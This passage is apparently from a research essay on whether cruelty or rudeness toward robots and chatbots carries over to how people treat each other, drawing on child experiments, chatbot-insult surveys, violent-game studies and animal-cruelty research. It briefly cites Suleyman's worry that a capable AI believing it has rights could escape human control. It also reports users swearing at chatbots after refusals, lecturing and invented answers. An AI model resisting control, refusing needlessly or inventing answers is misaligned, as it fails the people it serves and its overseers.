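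The setting probably matters as well. IEEE Spectrum describes an informal test by the radio show Radiolab, in which an adult asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. The children held the Barbie that way for a long time. The Furby, a furry talking toy, protests loudly when upside down, and the children worried that they were hurting it, although they knew it was a toy. Nobody was egging them on, and a cry that stops a child in that situation may have little effect among friends who find it funny.

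### Pity, curiosity and fear

Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, compared a robot's angry responses with polite ones. Each of 23 children aged 7 to 9 met four versions of the robot Robovie patrolling a room, with a different hat and name tag each time. When a child kept standing in the way, one version went on asking politely, while the other three became furious, quietly angry or reproachful, like an annoyed kindergarten teacher.

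The children blocked the polite robot 4.65 times on average and the furious one 2.91 times. Quiet anger and scolding made no significant difference, although the children recognised both as anger. None of the versions significantly changed the total time children spent in the robot's way, perhaps because a few children kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did. The blocking was milder than what happened in the mall, and an adult had approved it by first showing each child how to block the robot and inviting them to try.

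Fifteen of the children said afterwards that at least some of the robots seemed troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them, and 13 said they were curious or amused. One explained, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity". So children can think a robot seems troubled without feeling sorry for it, and even those who feel sorry may not stop. In Wieringa's experiments, by contrast, pitiful sounds did deter adults. Nishiwaki and colleagues also cite an anecdotal report by Scheeff and colleagues, in which boys were aggressive towards a robot. Angry expressions from the robot calmed the boys down, while its other emotional expressions tended to make things worse.

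Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it frightened children, although they did not measure this. Nine children called it scary, compared with seven for the scolding robot and five for the quiet one. A child who stops out of fear has not become kinder by Aristotle's standard, because the child would still like to continue. But fear might still teach something useful, since people do get angry when someone keeps blocking their way, and a robot that always stays polite gives a child the opposite impression.

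### Speech habits learned from a voice assistant

Parents often worry that children who order a voice assistant around will start to talk to people the same way. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether a speech habit can transfer from conversational agents to people. An animated character on a tablet told 22 children aged 5 to 10 that it sometimes spoke very slowly, and that saying "bungo", a nonsense word they could not have learned elsewhere, would remind it to speed up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder.

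Each child then talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher they had not met before, all of whom slowed their speech without mentioning the word. Parents tried again at home, usually within a day, and reported what happened:

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
| --- | --- |
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
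| A parent at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

Children quickly began using the word with their parents too. They said it to the characters matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully, often laughing. Several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word. When the researcher asked questions very slowly, most children waited patiently for her to finish, though some grinned or glanced at their parent.

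Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children pick up such routines easily but consider whom they are talking to before using them. This agrees with older research they review, in which even two-year-olds spoke differently to a parent than to an unfamiliar adult. These findings count against the idea that children apply whatever they practise on a machine to everyone. They are less reassuring for families, because children feel free to use new habits with their parents, who would presumably be the first to hear a rude one.

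However, "bungo" is a poor substitute for rudeness. It had no unkind meaning, and the children had used it for only a few minutes. The parents were also imitating the characters' strange speech, which encouraged the joke. A child who snaps at a voice assistant every day for a year is practising a tone of voice, and might use it with a parent without noticing the resemblance. According to the University of Washington (2021), Hiniker accepts that talking to these devices could still subtly influence the tone or language children use with people.

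There is some evidence of useful carry-over effects. Hiniker and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which autistic children spoke and interacted more with other people after interacting with a social robot than a comparison group did. In an experiment by Peter, Kühne and Barco, which Manoli and Pauketat (2023) describe in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, children gave more to other people after interacting with a helpful and generous robot than after interacting with a less helpful and generous one. The second result is a true carry-over effect, but the children may have been copying the robot. They had not practised being generous to it, so the result is evidence for machines as role models more than for moral habituation.

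### Robot dogs and real dogs

Children may also apply habits they learned with living things to machines. Manoli and Pauketat describe a 2016 study by Chernyak and Gary in which 5- and 7-year-olds who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than children who did not. Perhaps the children with dogs had learned to be gentle with them and applied this to anything doglike. If children do use the same habits with living things and machines, Darling's worry about children who kick robot dogs becomes more plausible.

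The researchers could not randomly assign dogs to families, though, and parents who keep a dog may also be stricter about gentleness in general. Habits may also transfer more easily from dogs to robots than the reverse. Children live with a dog for years, and it yelps, hides or bites when they are rough, so they have far more chance to learn from it than from a robot they meet once.

The robot's movement seems to matter to children too. Chernyak and Gary (2014), in *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*, linked a robot dog's moving by itself to better treatment by children. *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots* reports that children who saw a robot move autonomously were more likely to say that it could feel upset. Movement had no significant overall effect on the adults who struck Hexbugs, perhaps because adults are used to machines that move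 on their own.

### AI toys and school chatbots

A chatbot toy could give a child the daily repetition that these single sessions lack, and it can hold the kind of conversation that Robovie needed a hidden operator for. Recent studies of how children respond to artificial minds have mostly examined their attitudes towards the machine. In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), children were keener to befriend robots that could think or feel than a robot that could do neither, though their interest declined with age. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (2026), preschoolers' choices generally favoured humans over robots. The children also thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, which suggests that they distinguish between humans and robots when the stakes are high. Both results are one-step effects or judgements, and neither study measured whether the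 children became kinder or ruder to people.

Commentators have been more confident. Ross (2026), in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, writes that a habit of abusing chatbots can spread to how pupils treat classmates and teachers, but he offers this as a belief and cites no study of pupils' behaviour. He does raise a real practical problem. He uses polite prompts in front of students because he wants them to practise courtesy, but he fears that rules against abusing chatbots will teach them that chatbots are like people. His solution is to stay polite and explain that courtesy is practice for dealing with humans.

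That explanation may have a drawback. If Sweeney is right that a person's beliefs about a machine determine which habit they form, a pupil who fully understands that a chatbot feels nothing is less likely to become considerate by thanking it, as well as less likely to become cruel by insulting it.

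## How people treat robots and chatbots already in use

People rarely bully a robot while a researcher is watching. Bartneck and Keijsers point out that participants in experiments tend to be self-conscious and want to make a good impression, and that those who smash a robot on request may only be obeying. Incidents in streets, car parks and private chats avoid both problems, since nobody asked for the abuse. But researchers didn't control the machines' features in these incidents, so the incidents can only suggest which features matter.

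### Attacks on robots in public

hitchBOT was a cheerful robot about three feet tall, with a bucket-shaped body and pool noodles for arms. In 2015 it set out to hitchhike across the United States, relying on strangers to carry it. According to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, it covered just 300 miles. Two weeks into the trip, it turned up in the streets of Philadelphia with its head severed and its arms torn off.

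Popular Science suggests that hitchBOT might have fared better if it could have begged for mercy, but begging might also have encouraged attackers as curious as the children who kicked Robovie. Like Frank, hitchBOT already had a name, a personality and a story, which didn't save it in Philadelphia but may have protected it until then. It could not travel alone, so every mile depended on someone picking it up and treating it well. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* also describes an outpouring of grief after its destruction. The best-known case of cruelty to a robot therefore also involved a good deal of kindness, most of which made no headlines.

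The same bias affects all news about robot abuse, because a delivery robot that somebody kicks over may make the news, while one that finishes its round unharmed won't. To turn these stories into a rate of abuse, researchers would need to know how many robots were on the streets and how many people passed them. They would then need separate rates for robots with and without a face, a voice or a name.

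The attackers' motives also seem to have varied, and many may have had little to do with cruelty. A drunk man assaulted a K5, a patrol robot made by Knightscope, in a car park in Mountain View, California. An intruder fleeing a healthcare centre deliberately drove over another Knightscope robot. In San Francisco, residents reportedly knocked over a patrol robot and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter deployed it to monitor homeless people. Popular Science also reports that people have kicked over delivery robots, slashed the tyres of Waymo and Cruise driverless cars, and destroyed one Waymo by setting it on fire.

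The San Francisco residents were probably angry with the shelter, and some of the people who attack driverless cars may be worried about losing their jobs. People with these motives attack the machine as a stand-in for its owner. A driverless car has no face and does not cry out, so its attackers probably have little pity to override, and the Kantian argument hardly applies to them. Any habit they form is more likely to be one of vandalism than of ignoring suffering.

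Bartneck and Keijsers give a more general reason why people pick on robots. Robots are subordinate, nobody expects them to hit back, and they feel no pain, so attackers can tell themselves they have done nothing wrong. This would explain why the furious version of Robovie deterred some children, but not why the children in the mall who believed they were hurting the robot carried on.

Agnieszka Wykowska, a neuroscientist at the Italian Institute of Technology, suggests that people treat robots as an out-group and readily exclude them, as they might a stranger, because robots aren't human. If she is right, a sign that a robot is on the same side as the people around it may protect it more than a humanlike face would.

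### Attachment without a face

Bomb-disposal robots are an extreme example of machines on the same side as their users. In a talk that MIT Media Lab reported, Kate Darling said that soldiers look after these robots and repair them as though they were pets, although the robots neither look human nor act on their own. A humanlike form and autonomous movement were two of the features that seemed to matter most in other research. But these robots share the soldiers' work, approaching bombs so that soldiers don't have to. Working with a machine and depending on it can apparently lead people to care for it, as a face does in other robots.

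Some of this care may just be good maintenance. Soldiers whose lives depend on a robot have a reason to keep it working, and they clean their rifles carefully for the same reason. A soldier who wanted a damaged robot back instead of a newer replacement would be showing something closer to affection.

A soldier who repairs a robot every week for months gets repeated practice that laboratory experiments don't provide. The soldier also gets real feedback, as in a flight simulator, because a neglected robot breaks down. But learning to notice a worn cable is different from learning to notice that a comrade is frightened. Soldiers also learn to look after each other, so the habit of care may have spread from people to the robot rather than from the robot to people.

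Civilians also become attached to simple machines. Darling mentioned that people name their Roombas and feel sorry for them when they get stuck under the furniture. A Roomba has no face, but it moves on its own and gets stuck much as a small animal might. She also described a Japanese manufacturer whose robots "stretch" alongside the workers to encourage the workers to see them as colleagues. A factory where only some robots stretched would be a good place to test Wykowska's idea, by comparing how often workers kicked or swore at each kind.

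### How often people insult chatbots

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, according to a study by the analytics company Searchable. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* reports that the company analysed 8 million messages sent between September 2025 and September 2026. Searchable counted what people wrote instead of asking them about it, so the result doesn't depend on question wording or on whether people admit to being rude.

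NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports that the company Searchable found 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000, counting swear words and slurs. A count like this can easily mix swearing about a problem with insults to the chatbot. For example, a programmer who types that the damn code still won't run may not be insulting anyone.

A third of users is also less alarming than it sounds. 24 Канал says that a third of users are abusive "regularly", but the figure includes anyone who swore once in a year. If a person swears in a proportion $p$ of their messages, the chance that they swear at least once in $n$ messages is roughly

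$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Someone who swears in one message in a thousand has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 400 messages, and an 86% chance in 2,000. A population of fairly patient people could therefore produce Searchable's headline figure, and heavy users would look ruder than light users even if both were equally patient. The number of people who insult a chatbot every day is the important one for moral habituation, and Searchable's figure doesn't measure it.

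Other estimates vary widely. Only 6% of 1,005 respondents to a survey by the German industry association Bitkom said they had insulted a chatbot (heise online, *Men insult AI bots*). TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most people in a survey by Tidio, which sells chatbots, had sworn at one. The German figure may be lower partly because people can swear at a chatbot without considering it an insult, and because they may not remember or admit insulting one.

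The studies do agree that men are ruder to chatbots than women are. In the Bitkom survey, 9% of men and 3% of women had insulted a chatbot, and Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women. Searchable's figure is more informative because it is a rate per word, so it doesn't depend on how much each group uses chatbots. In the Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, 葉 (2026) also reports that people aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, and that users in New Jersey swore half as much as users in Nevada.

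### What provokes the insults

In Searchable's study, 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood a request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. This fits the experiment in which students hit "stupid" robots more often than "smart" ones. Whether a machine does what people ask may affect how often they abuse it as much as its face or cries do, although most discussion of robot abuse concerns those features.

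Swearing doesn't seem to help users get their complaints resolved. By the end of the conversation, the chatbot had resolved 31% of complaints that contained swearing and 41% of calm ones, according to 24 Канал. 葉 gives lower figures, 24% and 35%, with a similar gap. Swearing may not cause the difference, because people probably swear most about problems the chatbot can't solve. Still, people tend to repeat what works, so if swearing doesn't help, users have one less reason to make a habit of it, though the relief it brings could be reason enough.

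Chris Donnelly, Searchable's chief executive, supports Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models, partly because he thinks it could curb demeaning behaviour that might spread to how people treat each other. His company's study gives no evidence of this spread because it covers only messages to chatbots. Even if researchers found that the rudest chatbot users were also the rudest colleagues, a bad temper that predated their chatbot use would explain this at least as well as practice at being rude to chatbots would.

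Nobody seems to have followed these users to see how they treat other people. Comparing their messages to colleagues from before and after they began insulting a chatbot would help. A software update that suddenly made one chatbot worse would provide better evidence, because it would provoke patient and impatient people alike. If its users were ruder to their colleagues a few months later, and users of a rival chatbot were not, temper alone could not explain the difference.

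Temper also probably doesn't fully explain how people talk to chatbots. In Tidio's survey, users were often both polite and rude in the same conversation, and people who swore at a chatbot still thanked it. If both the politeness and the rudeness carry over to how users treat people, the effect on their character would depend on the balance between the two, which can't be measured by counting only insults.

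### Why people say please

Politeness to AI is common. In December 2024, TechRadar's publisher, Future, surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States and Britain. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67% of American AI users and 71% of British ones were polite to AI. Most of the rest wanted to be quick. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a survey of 2,000 people, 25% said they were functional rather than polite and usually left out "please" and "thanks".

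Some people are polite to AI out of caution rather than kindness. About 12% of Future's respondents said they feared that being rude would have consequences later, and 39% of Talker Research's thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day count in some way. By Aristotle's standard, someone who thanks a chatbot in case it later takes revenge is being prudent, not kind, though the practice could still be a first step towards kindness.

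Many people probably say "please" to a chatbot because they say it to everyone, much as children who have a dog at home carry their gentleness over to a robot dog. Considerate people would thank a chatbot anyway, so surveys of politeness can't show that thanking one makes anyone more considerate.

Curt commands to chatbots deserve more attention than they get. Someone who types them all day isn't being cruel and feels no pity that the habit could wear down, so neither Kant nor Sparrow gives much reason to worry. But they are practising a way of asking for things, perhaps dozens of times for every time someone else swears at a chatbot. If any habit carries over to colleagues, curtness may be more likely to do so than cruelty.

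### Virtual girlfriends and BadClaude

Some abuse of chatbots has no obvious connection to wrong answers. Popular Science's *13 percent of AI chat bot users in the US* describes a growing market for "virtual girlfriends" and many examples of men repeatedly treating them in ways that would count as abuse of a real partner. These products typically have a name, a picture and a personality, and they express affection. Such features evidently don't stop everyone from being cruel, and they may even attract some users who want a victim that seems to mind, as Keijsers and colleagues suggested about bullying.

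These examples don't show how common such abuse is, and the conversations that become public are probably the most shocking ones. But if what carries over to people depends on how similar the acts are, this abuse is more worrying than swearing at a coding assistant, because the user is practising how to speak to a partner, in words he could use unchanged at home.

BadClaude, the whip program that disturbed Regev, has a much less lifelike target: Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which runs in a text window and has no body to hit. Infra Learning Club's *Can a Whip Speed Up Claude Code?* explains that the program simulates the whip's physics, including how it bends and rebounds, and types one of five preset phrases when the user releases it. The instructions in GitFrog1111's *OpenWhip*, published under the program's other name, refer to Claude as "him".

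This complicates Flattery's advice to leave out features that make a machine seem to suffer. Anthropic gave Claude Code no body to whip, but within days of the program's appearance anyone could add a whip for free. However, BadClaude adds only the whip. Claude doesn't flinch or cry out, so the user has no distress to ignore. Interrupting a program is also an odd way to make it faster, which suggests that people use the whip for the joke or for relief.

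HubLens' *badclaude* (2026), a page archived on 9 April, describes the project as an initial release with plans for better whip physics and usage logs. The author's instructions jokingly describe the logs as a record of who whipped Claude and how often, for "when the robots come". Psychologists could use the logs to see whether people crack the whip once, laugh and delete it, or keep it for months and use it more often over time. They could then compare this with how the same people speak to a junior colleague who works slowly.

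## Evidence from violent games and cruelty to animals

Nobody has yet followed people who mistreat robots or AI systems for long enough to see whether they come to treat other people worse. Researchers have followed players of violent video games, often over years, and have traced the criminal records of people who were cruel to animals. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) links the violence boys watched before starting school to their aggression 11 years later. Robots and AI systems differ from both game characters and animals, so the relevance of each comparison depends on which features they share.

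### Violent games and aggression

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies with over 17,000 participants, mostly children and teenagers, in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*. Each study measured violent play first and physical aggression between three months and four years later. When the researchers controlled for how aggressive the players already were, the effect was 0.106, so someone whose violent play was one standard deviation above average was later about a tenth of a standard deviation more aggressive. The effect fell to 0.078 when they included all their other controls.

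Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, got similar numbers but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children* (2015), he reviewed 101 studies of children and adolescents, found a correlation of 0.06 between game play and aggression, and called the influence of games minimal. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059.

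The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about what it means. The margins of error overlap (0.053 to 0.102 for Prescott's lower estimate, 0.034 to 0.084 for Drummond's). If the effect is treated as an ordinary correlation $r$ between two bell-shaped measures, the share of heavier-than-average players who are also more aggressive than average is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

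That gives 52.5% for Prescott's 0.078 and 51.9% for Drummond's 0.059, compared with 50% if there were no link at all.

Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat any effect below 0.10 as too small to matter, because poor questionnaires and participants who guess the hypothesis can produce correlations of that size. That threshold is debatable. One reviewer of their paper argued for about 0.04, which their result would have exceeded, and another for about 0.2. Their better argument is that effects are smaller in higher-quality studies. In the ten samples that met at least three of six standards, such as using a validated measure of aggression or independent ratings of each game's violence, the average effect was 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That calculation was exploratory, but a preregistered analysis found the same pattern. Effects were also slightly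 smaller over longer follow-ups, whereas a habit that builds up with practice should produce larger ones.

The sides also disagree about why the effect differs by ethnicity. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants and no significant effect among Hispanic ones. In Dartmouth's *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), Sargent remarks that the field's most notable critic had worked mainly with Hispanic populations. Drummond and colleagues reply that most of the studies of Hispanic participants, which came from Laredo, Texas, also used highly validated measures of aggression, so better measurement could explain the lack of a significant effect.

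In 2020 the American Psychological Association revisited a 2015 resolution on games because journalists and politicians had cited it as evidence that games cause mass shootings. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024), the association said there was insufficient evidence that violent games cause violent behaviour. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* described the association's position as being that no causal link exists, which is a stronger claim. International Business Times' *Do Video Games Cause Violence* reports that the association also described a small but reliable relationship with milder aggression, such as yelling and pushing. Milder aggression is the relevant outcome here because people usually worry that someone who abuses a chatbot will snap at a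 colleague.

Part of that relationship may exist because aggressive people like violent games. In *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression*, Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015) followed German gamers and found that among 14- to 17-year-olds, aggression predicted later violent play, but not the reverse. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, neither predicted the other.

Players of violent games may differ from other teenagers in many ways. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy*, addressed this problem by comparing teenagers with themselves at times when they played more violently or less violently than usual. This removes the lasting differences between people and comes closer to testing habituation. The researchers surveyed over 3,000 Czech adolescents four times, six months apart, and found no significant effect of violent games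 on aggression.

Their data are now disputed. Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, criticised the study's measures and statistics and reanalysed its data. They found a strong positive link between violent play and aggression when comparing different people, but a negative link within the same person. So even the critics' reanalysis gives no sign that teenagers become more aggressive from more violent play than usual. It does suggest that they later become slightly worse at understanding others' feelings, though not at sharing them. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, reply that results vary with the analyst's choices and don't consistently support the theory that games cause aggression. Other null results have also been criticised.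 *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) attributes a well-known one, by Przybylski and Weinstein, to poor measures and excessive statistical controls, and finds the usual link after correcting them.

### Playing the villain

Besides any effect on aggression, doing wrong in a violent game might make players more sensitive to wrongdoing. Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* by having students play a shooting game for about ten minutes as either a terrorist or a United Nations soldier. Those who played terrorists felt guiltier, by about half a standard deviation. The guiltier players felt, the more importance they gave afterwards to care (a correlation of 0.28) and fairness (0.35), the two values that unjustified killing violates. Guilt had no significant correlation with loyalty, authority or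 purity.

The researchers conclude that guilt made players more morally sensitive, but they randomised only the role. Caring people may feel guiltier about shooting someone, which would produce the same correlations. The researchers reply that an earlier study measured these values before play and found almost no correlation with later guilt. That supports their conclusion, though it relies on comparing two separate studies. The role made no significant difference to care (0.07) or fairness (0.13) among the 68 players analysed. Even if the researchers are right, they could hardly have detected such a difference, because their model implies an effect on care of only 0.08 (the role's effect on guilt, 0.24, multiplied by guilt's effect on care, 0.32).

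In *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* (2017), Grizzard and colleagues had people play a violent game as a terrorist or a soldier for four days, and the game aroused less guilt with repetition. On the fifth day everyone played a new game as a terrorist, and those who had already played as terrorists felt less guilty than those who had played as soldiers. Both groups had played the same violent game, so playing the villain must have had an effect beyond exposure to violence. This is direct evidence of desensitisation, and close to the comparison between harsh and neutral treatment that robot research lacks. The researchers also set out to learn whether the effect extends to real life, but the carry-over they report is from one game to another.

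In University at Buffalo (2016), Grizzard offers two possible explanations for players' reduced guilt. Repeated play may dull their response to anything that would normally make them feel guilty, or they may learn to see the game as artificial and ignore details that don't help them win. If the first explanation applies to someone who no longer pities a squealing robot, that person may also feel less for a crying child. If the second applies, they have correctly learned to see the robot as artificial, and the child should still move them.

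Research on people's responses to real pain favours the second explanation. *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) found that a few weeks of violent play did not change how participants' brains or behaviour responded to other people's pain. The participants were men with little gaming experience (Roy and Coll, 2024, *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*), so years of play could still have an effect. *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference in the brain's response to pain between 18 people used to violent games and 17 who were not, but 35 people are too few to rule out a modest one. *Does playing violent video games cause aggression* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) tested aggression,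 empathy and social skills before and after a long period of violent play, and *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* lists it among the studies that found no significant effect.

However, *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020) reports negligible links between violent games and aggressive behaviour but stronger links with desensitisation. It also reports that weak methods probably inflated the figures. If both results hold, some players feel less distress at suffering but do not treat people any worse, like experienced nurses.

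### From animals to people

In criminology, the graduation hypothesis is the idea that people progress from hurting animals to hurting people. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman* traces it partly to a 1961 study of 100 psychiatric patients, in which MacDonald named childhood cruelty to animals, bed-wetting and fire-setting as signs of a future killer. Ascione's *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* cites a study of American school shootings in which 5 of the 11 attackers had allegedly abused animals. Both studies looked back at the histories of people who were already disturbed or violent, so neither can show what share of children who are cruel to animals become violent.

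PETA's *Information for Prosecutors, Judges* (2021) gives a better-known figure, that animal abusers are five times as likely as others to commit a violent crime against a person. PETA attributes it to research by Northeastern University and an animal welfare society in Massachusetts. The sociologist Arnold Arluke and his colleagues there had tracked 153 animal abusers. Animal People's *Animal /child abuse* (1997) reported that 70% of them had committed other crimes and 38% violent ones, and that cruelty to animals usually came first.

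The full study, which Arluke and colleagues published in 1999, contradicts the last point. They compared the abusers with 153 neighbours and found that the abusers were more likely to be violent. But the abusers were also more likely to commit property, drug and public disorder offences, and their cruelty was no more likely to come before their violence than after it. If hurting animals trained people to hurt people, the cruelty should usually have come first, and there would be little reason for it to be associated with theft.

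But official records are a poor guide to the order of events, because a nine-year-old who tortures a cat seldom gets a criminal record for it. The study therefore weakens the graduation hypothesis without refuting it. Later research raises the same doubt about whether the link is specific to violence. A 2013 meta-analysis of 14 studies found that violent prisoners and patients were more likely to have been cruel to animals than non-violent ones. But in five other studies, cruelty to animals correlated as strongly with non-violent offending as with violent offending, at least in samples that included men. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* (Gullone, 2011) treats animal abuse as one form of antisocial behaviour among others. Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* suggests that the social and economic conditions behind crime in general may explain much of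 the link.

Cruelty to animals can still be a useful warning sign. Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence*, call violence to animals a strong predictor of violence to people, though not in every case. But as with cruelty to robots, this correlation is not evidence that the cruelty made anyone worse.

Some kinds of animal cruelty are more closely linked to other crimes and later violence than others. American University's *New Research Identifies Key Differences Between Intentional Animal Abuse and Neglect* (2022) reports that 20% of intentional cruelty crimes occurred together with another offence, compared with 3% of neglect cases. Tallichet and Hensley (2009), in *Social and Emotional Context of Childhood and Adolescent Animal Cruelty*, found that hurting animals in secret was more closely linked to later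 violence than hurting them in a group. If the same holds for machines, a man who torments a companion chatbot alone is more worrying than the boys who kicked Robovie in front of their friends.

### Which comparison fits which machine

| | Violent game | Cruelty to a pet | Kicking a robot dog | Insulting a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the person pretending? | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
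| Does the victim suffer? | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Is there a continuing relationship? | Rarely | Usually | If the person owns the robot | Often |
| Is the act physically like hurting a person? | No | Yes | Yes | No, but it is like insulting one in writing |
| Does the victim's reply adapt to the person? | Little | Yes, without words | Usually little | Yes, in words |

Violent games are the best comparison for cases where people are pretending, as with BadClaude's cartoon whip. They suggest little or no carry-over to behavior outside the pretense, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 at most. Researchers would need about 1,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, and about 2,200 for one of 0.06, so a null result from a study of a hundred people would be very weak evidence against an effect of this size.

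The prediction is much less certain for people who are really angry. Johannes and colleagues (2022) describe the leading theory, which holds that violent games arouse players, who repeatedly carry the arousal and anger into the rest of their lives. Critics find this implausible for games. It is more plausible for someone who spends every working day swearing at a chatbot that fails to follow instructions, because that person's anger is real from the start.

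The comparison with animals is weakest on suffering, because someone who beats a dog is normally willing to cause pain, while someone who beats a robot may only be willing to damage an object. PETA's fivefold figure is therefore not evidence about robot owners in general. It is a little more relevant to children who think the robot feels pain, as half the abusers in the Osaka mall did. Even for them, it only weakly supports treating abuse as a warning sign, since many were curious or showing off.

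An abuser can use someone's continuing relationship with a pet to intimidate them. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* (2025) reports that 50 to 75% of women with violent partners say the partner has harmed or threatened a pet, as part of a pattern of intimidation. The man hurts the pet to frighten the woman, so this can happen without a habit of cruelty carrying over from animals to people. He could do the same by damaging a robot her child loves or deleting a companion chatbot she confides in. Such abuse is reasonable to expect as these machines become common, but the figures can't be used to predict how being cruel to one's own chatbot in private affects a person.

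Someone who kicks a robot dog makes the movement they would use on a real one, whereas someone playing a violent game only presses buttons. Darling adds in BBC Science Focus that people respond to physical motion so readily that they will treat even a randomly moving stick as if it were alive. The nearest evidence on repeated physical violence comes from slaughterhouses. According to *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman*, Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the work might lead to violence against women and children, and most of the extra violent crime around slaughterhouses seems to be domestic violence and child abuse. Slaughterhouse workers kill for a wage and need not enjoy it, much like an engineer who kicks a robot all week to test its balance. But crime rates around a plant don't show who committed the crimes, and the workers, unlike the engineer, kill living animals. The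 evidence is enough to justify testing whether repeatedly kicking robots affects people's character, but too weak to predict that it does.

Research on violent games and animal cruelty has no good counterpart to a chatbot's replies. Most game characters follow a script. A dog learns to cower or keep away, but it can't apologise, argue or ask what is wrong. A chatbot can do all three, in the same kind of window its user writes to colleagues in. Grizzard's five-day experiment would be easy to adapt to test whether this matters. Half the players could face victims with scripted lines and the other half victims that answer whatever the player types. On the fifth day, everyone could work with a slow and apologetic human partner.

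## How designers should weigh these features

People in the United States keep kicking delivery robots and knocking them over, and heise's *Study* suggests that a few snivelling sounds from the robots might discourage this. Wieringa found that pitiful sounds made people unwilling to shake a robot again, which supports the idea. But the sounds would also give passers-by a false impression of what the robot is, and the company could exploit their pity. If Kim and McGill are right, robots that seem emotional may even lower people's view of each other. Designers have to weigh these drawbacks against fewer broken robots and a possible but untested benefit to the character of people who would otherwise have kicked them.

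### How lifelike a machine should be

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would leave the sounds out. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people should build, market and think of robots as servants they own. People decide what a robot looks like and what goals it has, so if a robot makes its owner feel obliged to it, the designer has made a mistake. Bryson thinks humanising robots dehumanises real people, because it leads people to give machines time and concern that other people need, and to hold machines responsible for decisions that their makers or owners should answer for.

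Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants chatbot makers to show similar restraint. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned against "seemingly conscious AI", systems that show the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they are conscious. He thinks designers should keep chatbots from claiming to suffer or to want to go on living. His reasons have little to do with users' habits. In a later essay, quoted in Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026), he argues that people might be unable to control a highly capable AI that believed it had rights.

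People feel little pity for a machine that looks like a tool, so using it does little to wear their pity down, but they can still practise other habits on it, such as curtness. Making a chatbot look like a tool is also harder than making a robot look like one. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) distinguish cues that designers add on purpose, such as a name or a voice, from cues that a language model learns because people wrote its training text and described their own feelings in it. A designer can quickly delete a name, but removing the learned cues takes further training, and fluent language would still be a humanlike cue.

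In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose that designers build machines to arouse the emotions that the machines' actual capacities and moral status warrant. A vacuum cleaner that whimpers overshoots, because it arouses pity for something that cannot suffer. A conscious machine that looked like a filing cabinet would undershoot, and people might mistreat it without misgivings. Designers of a delivery robot would do the same thing under this policy as under Bryson's.

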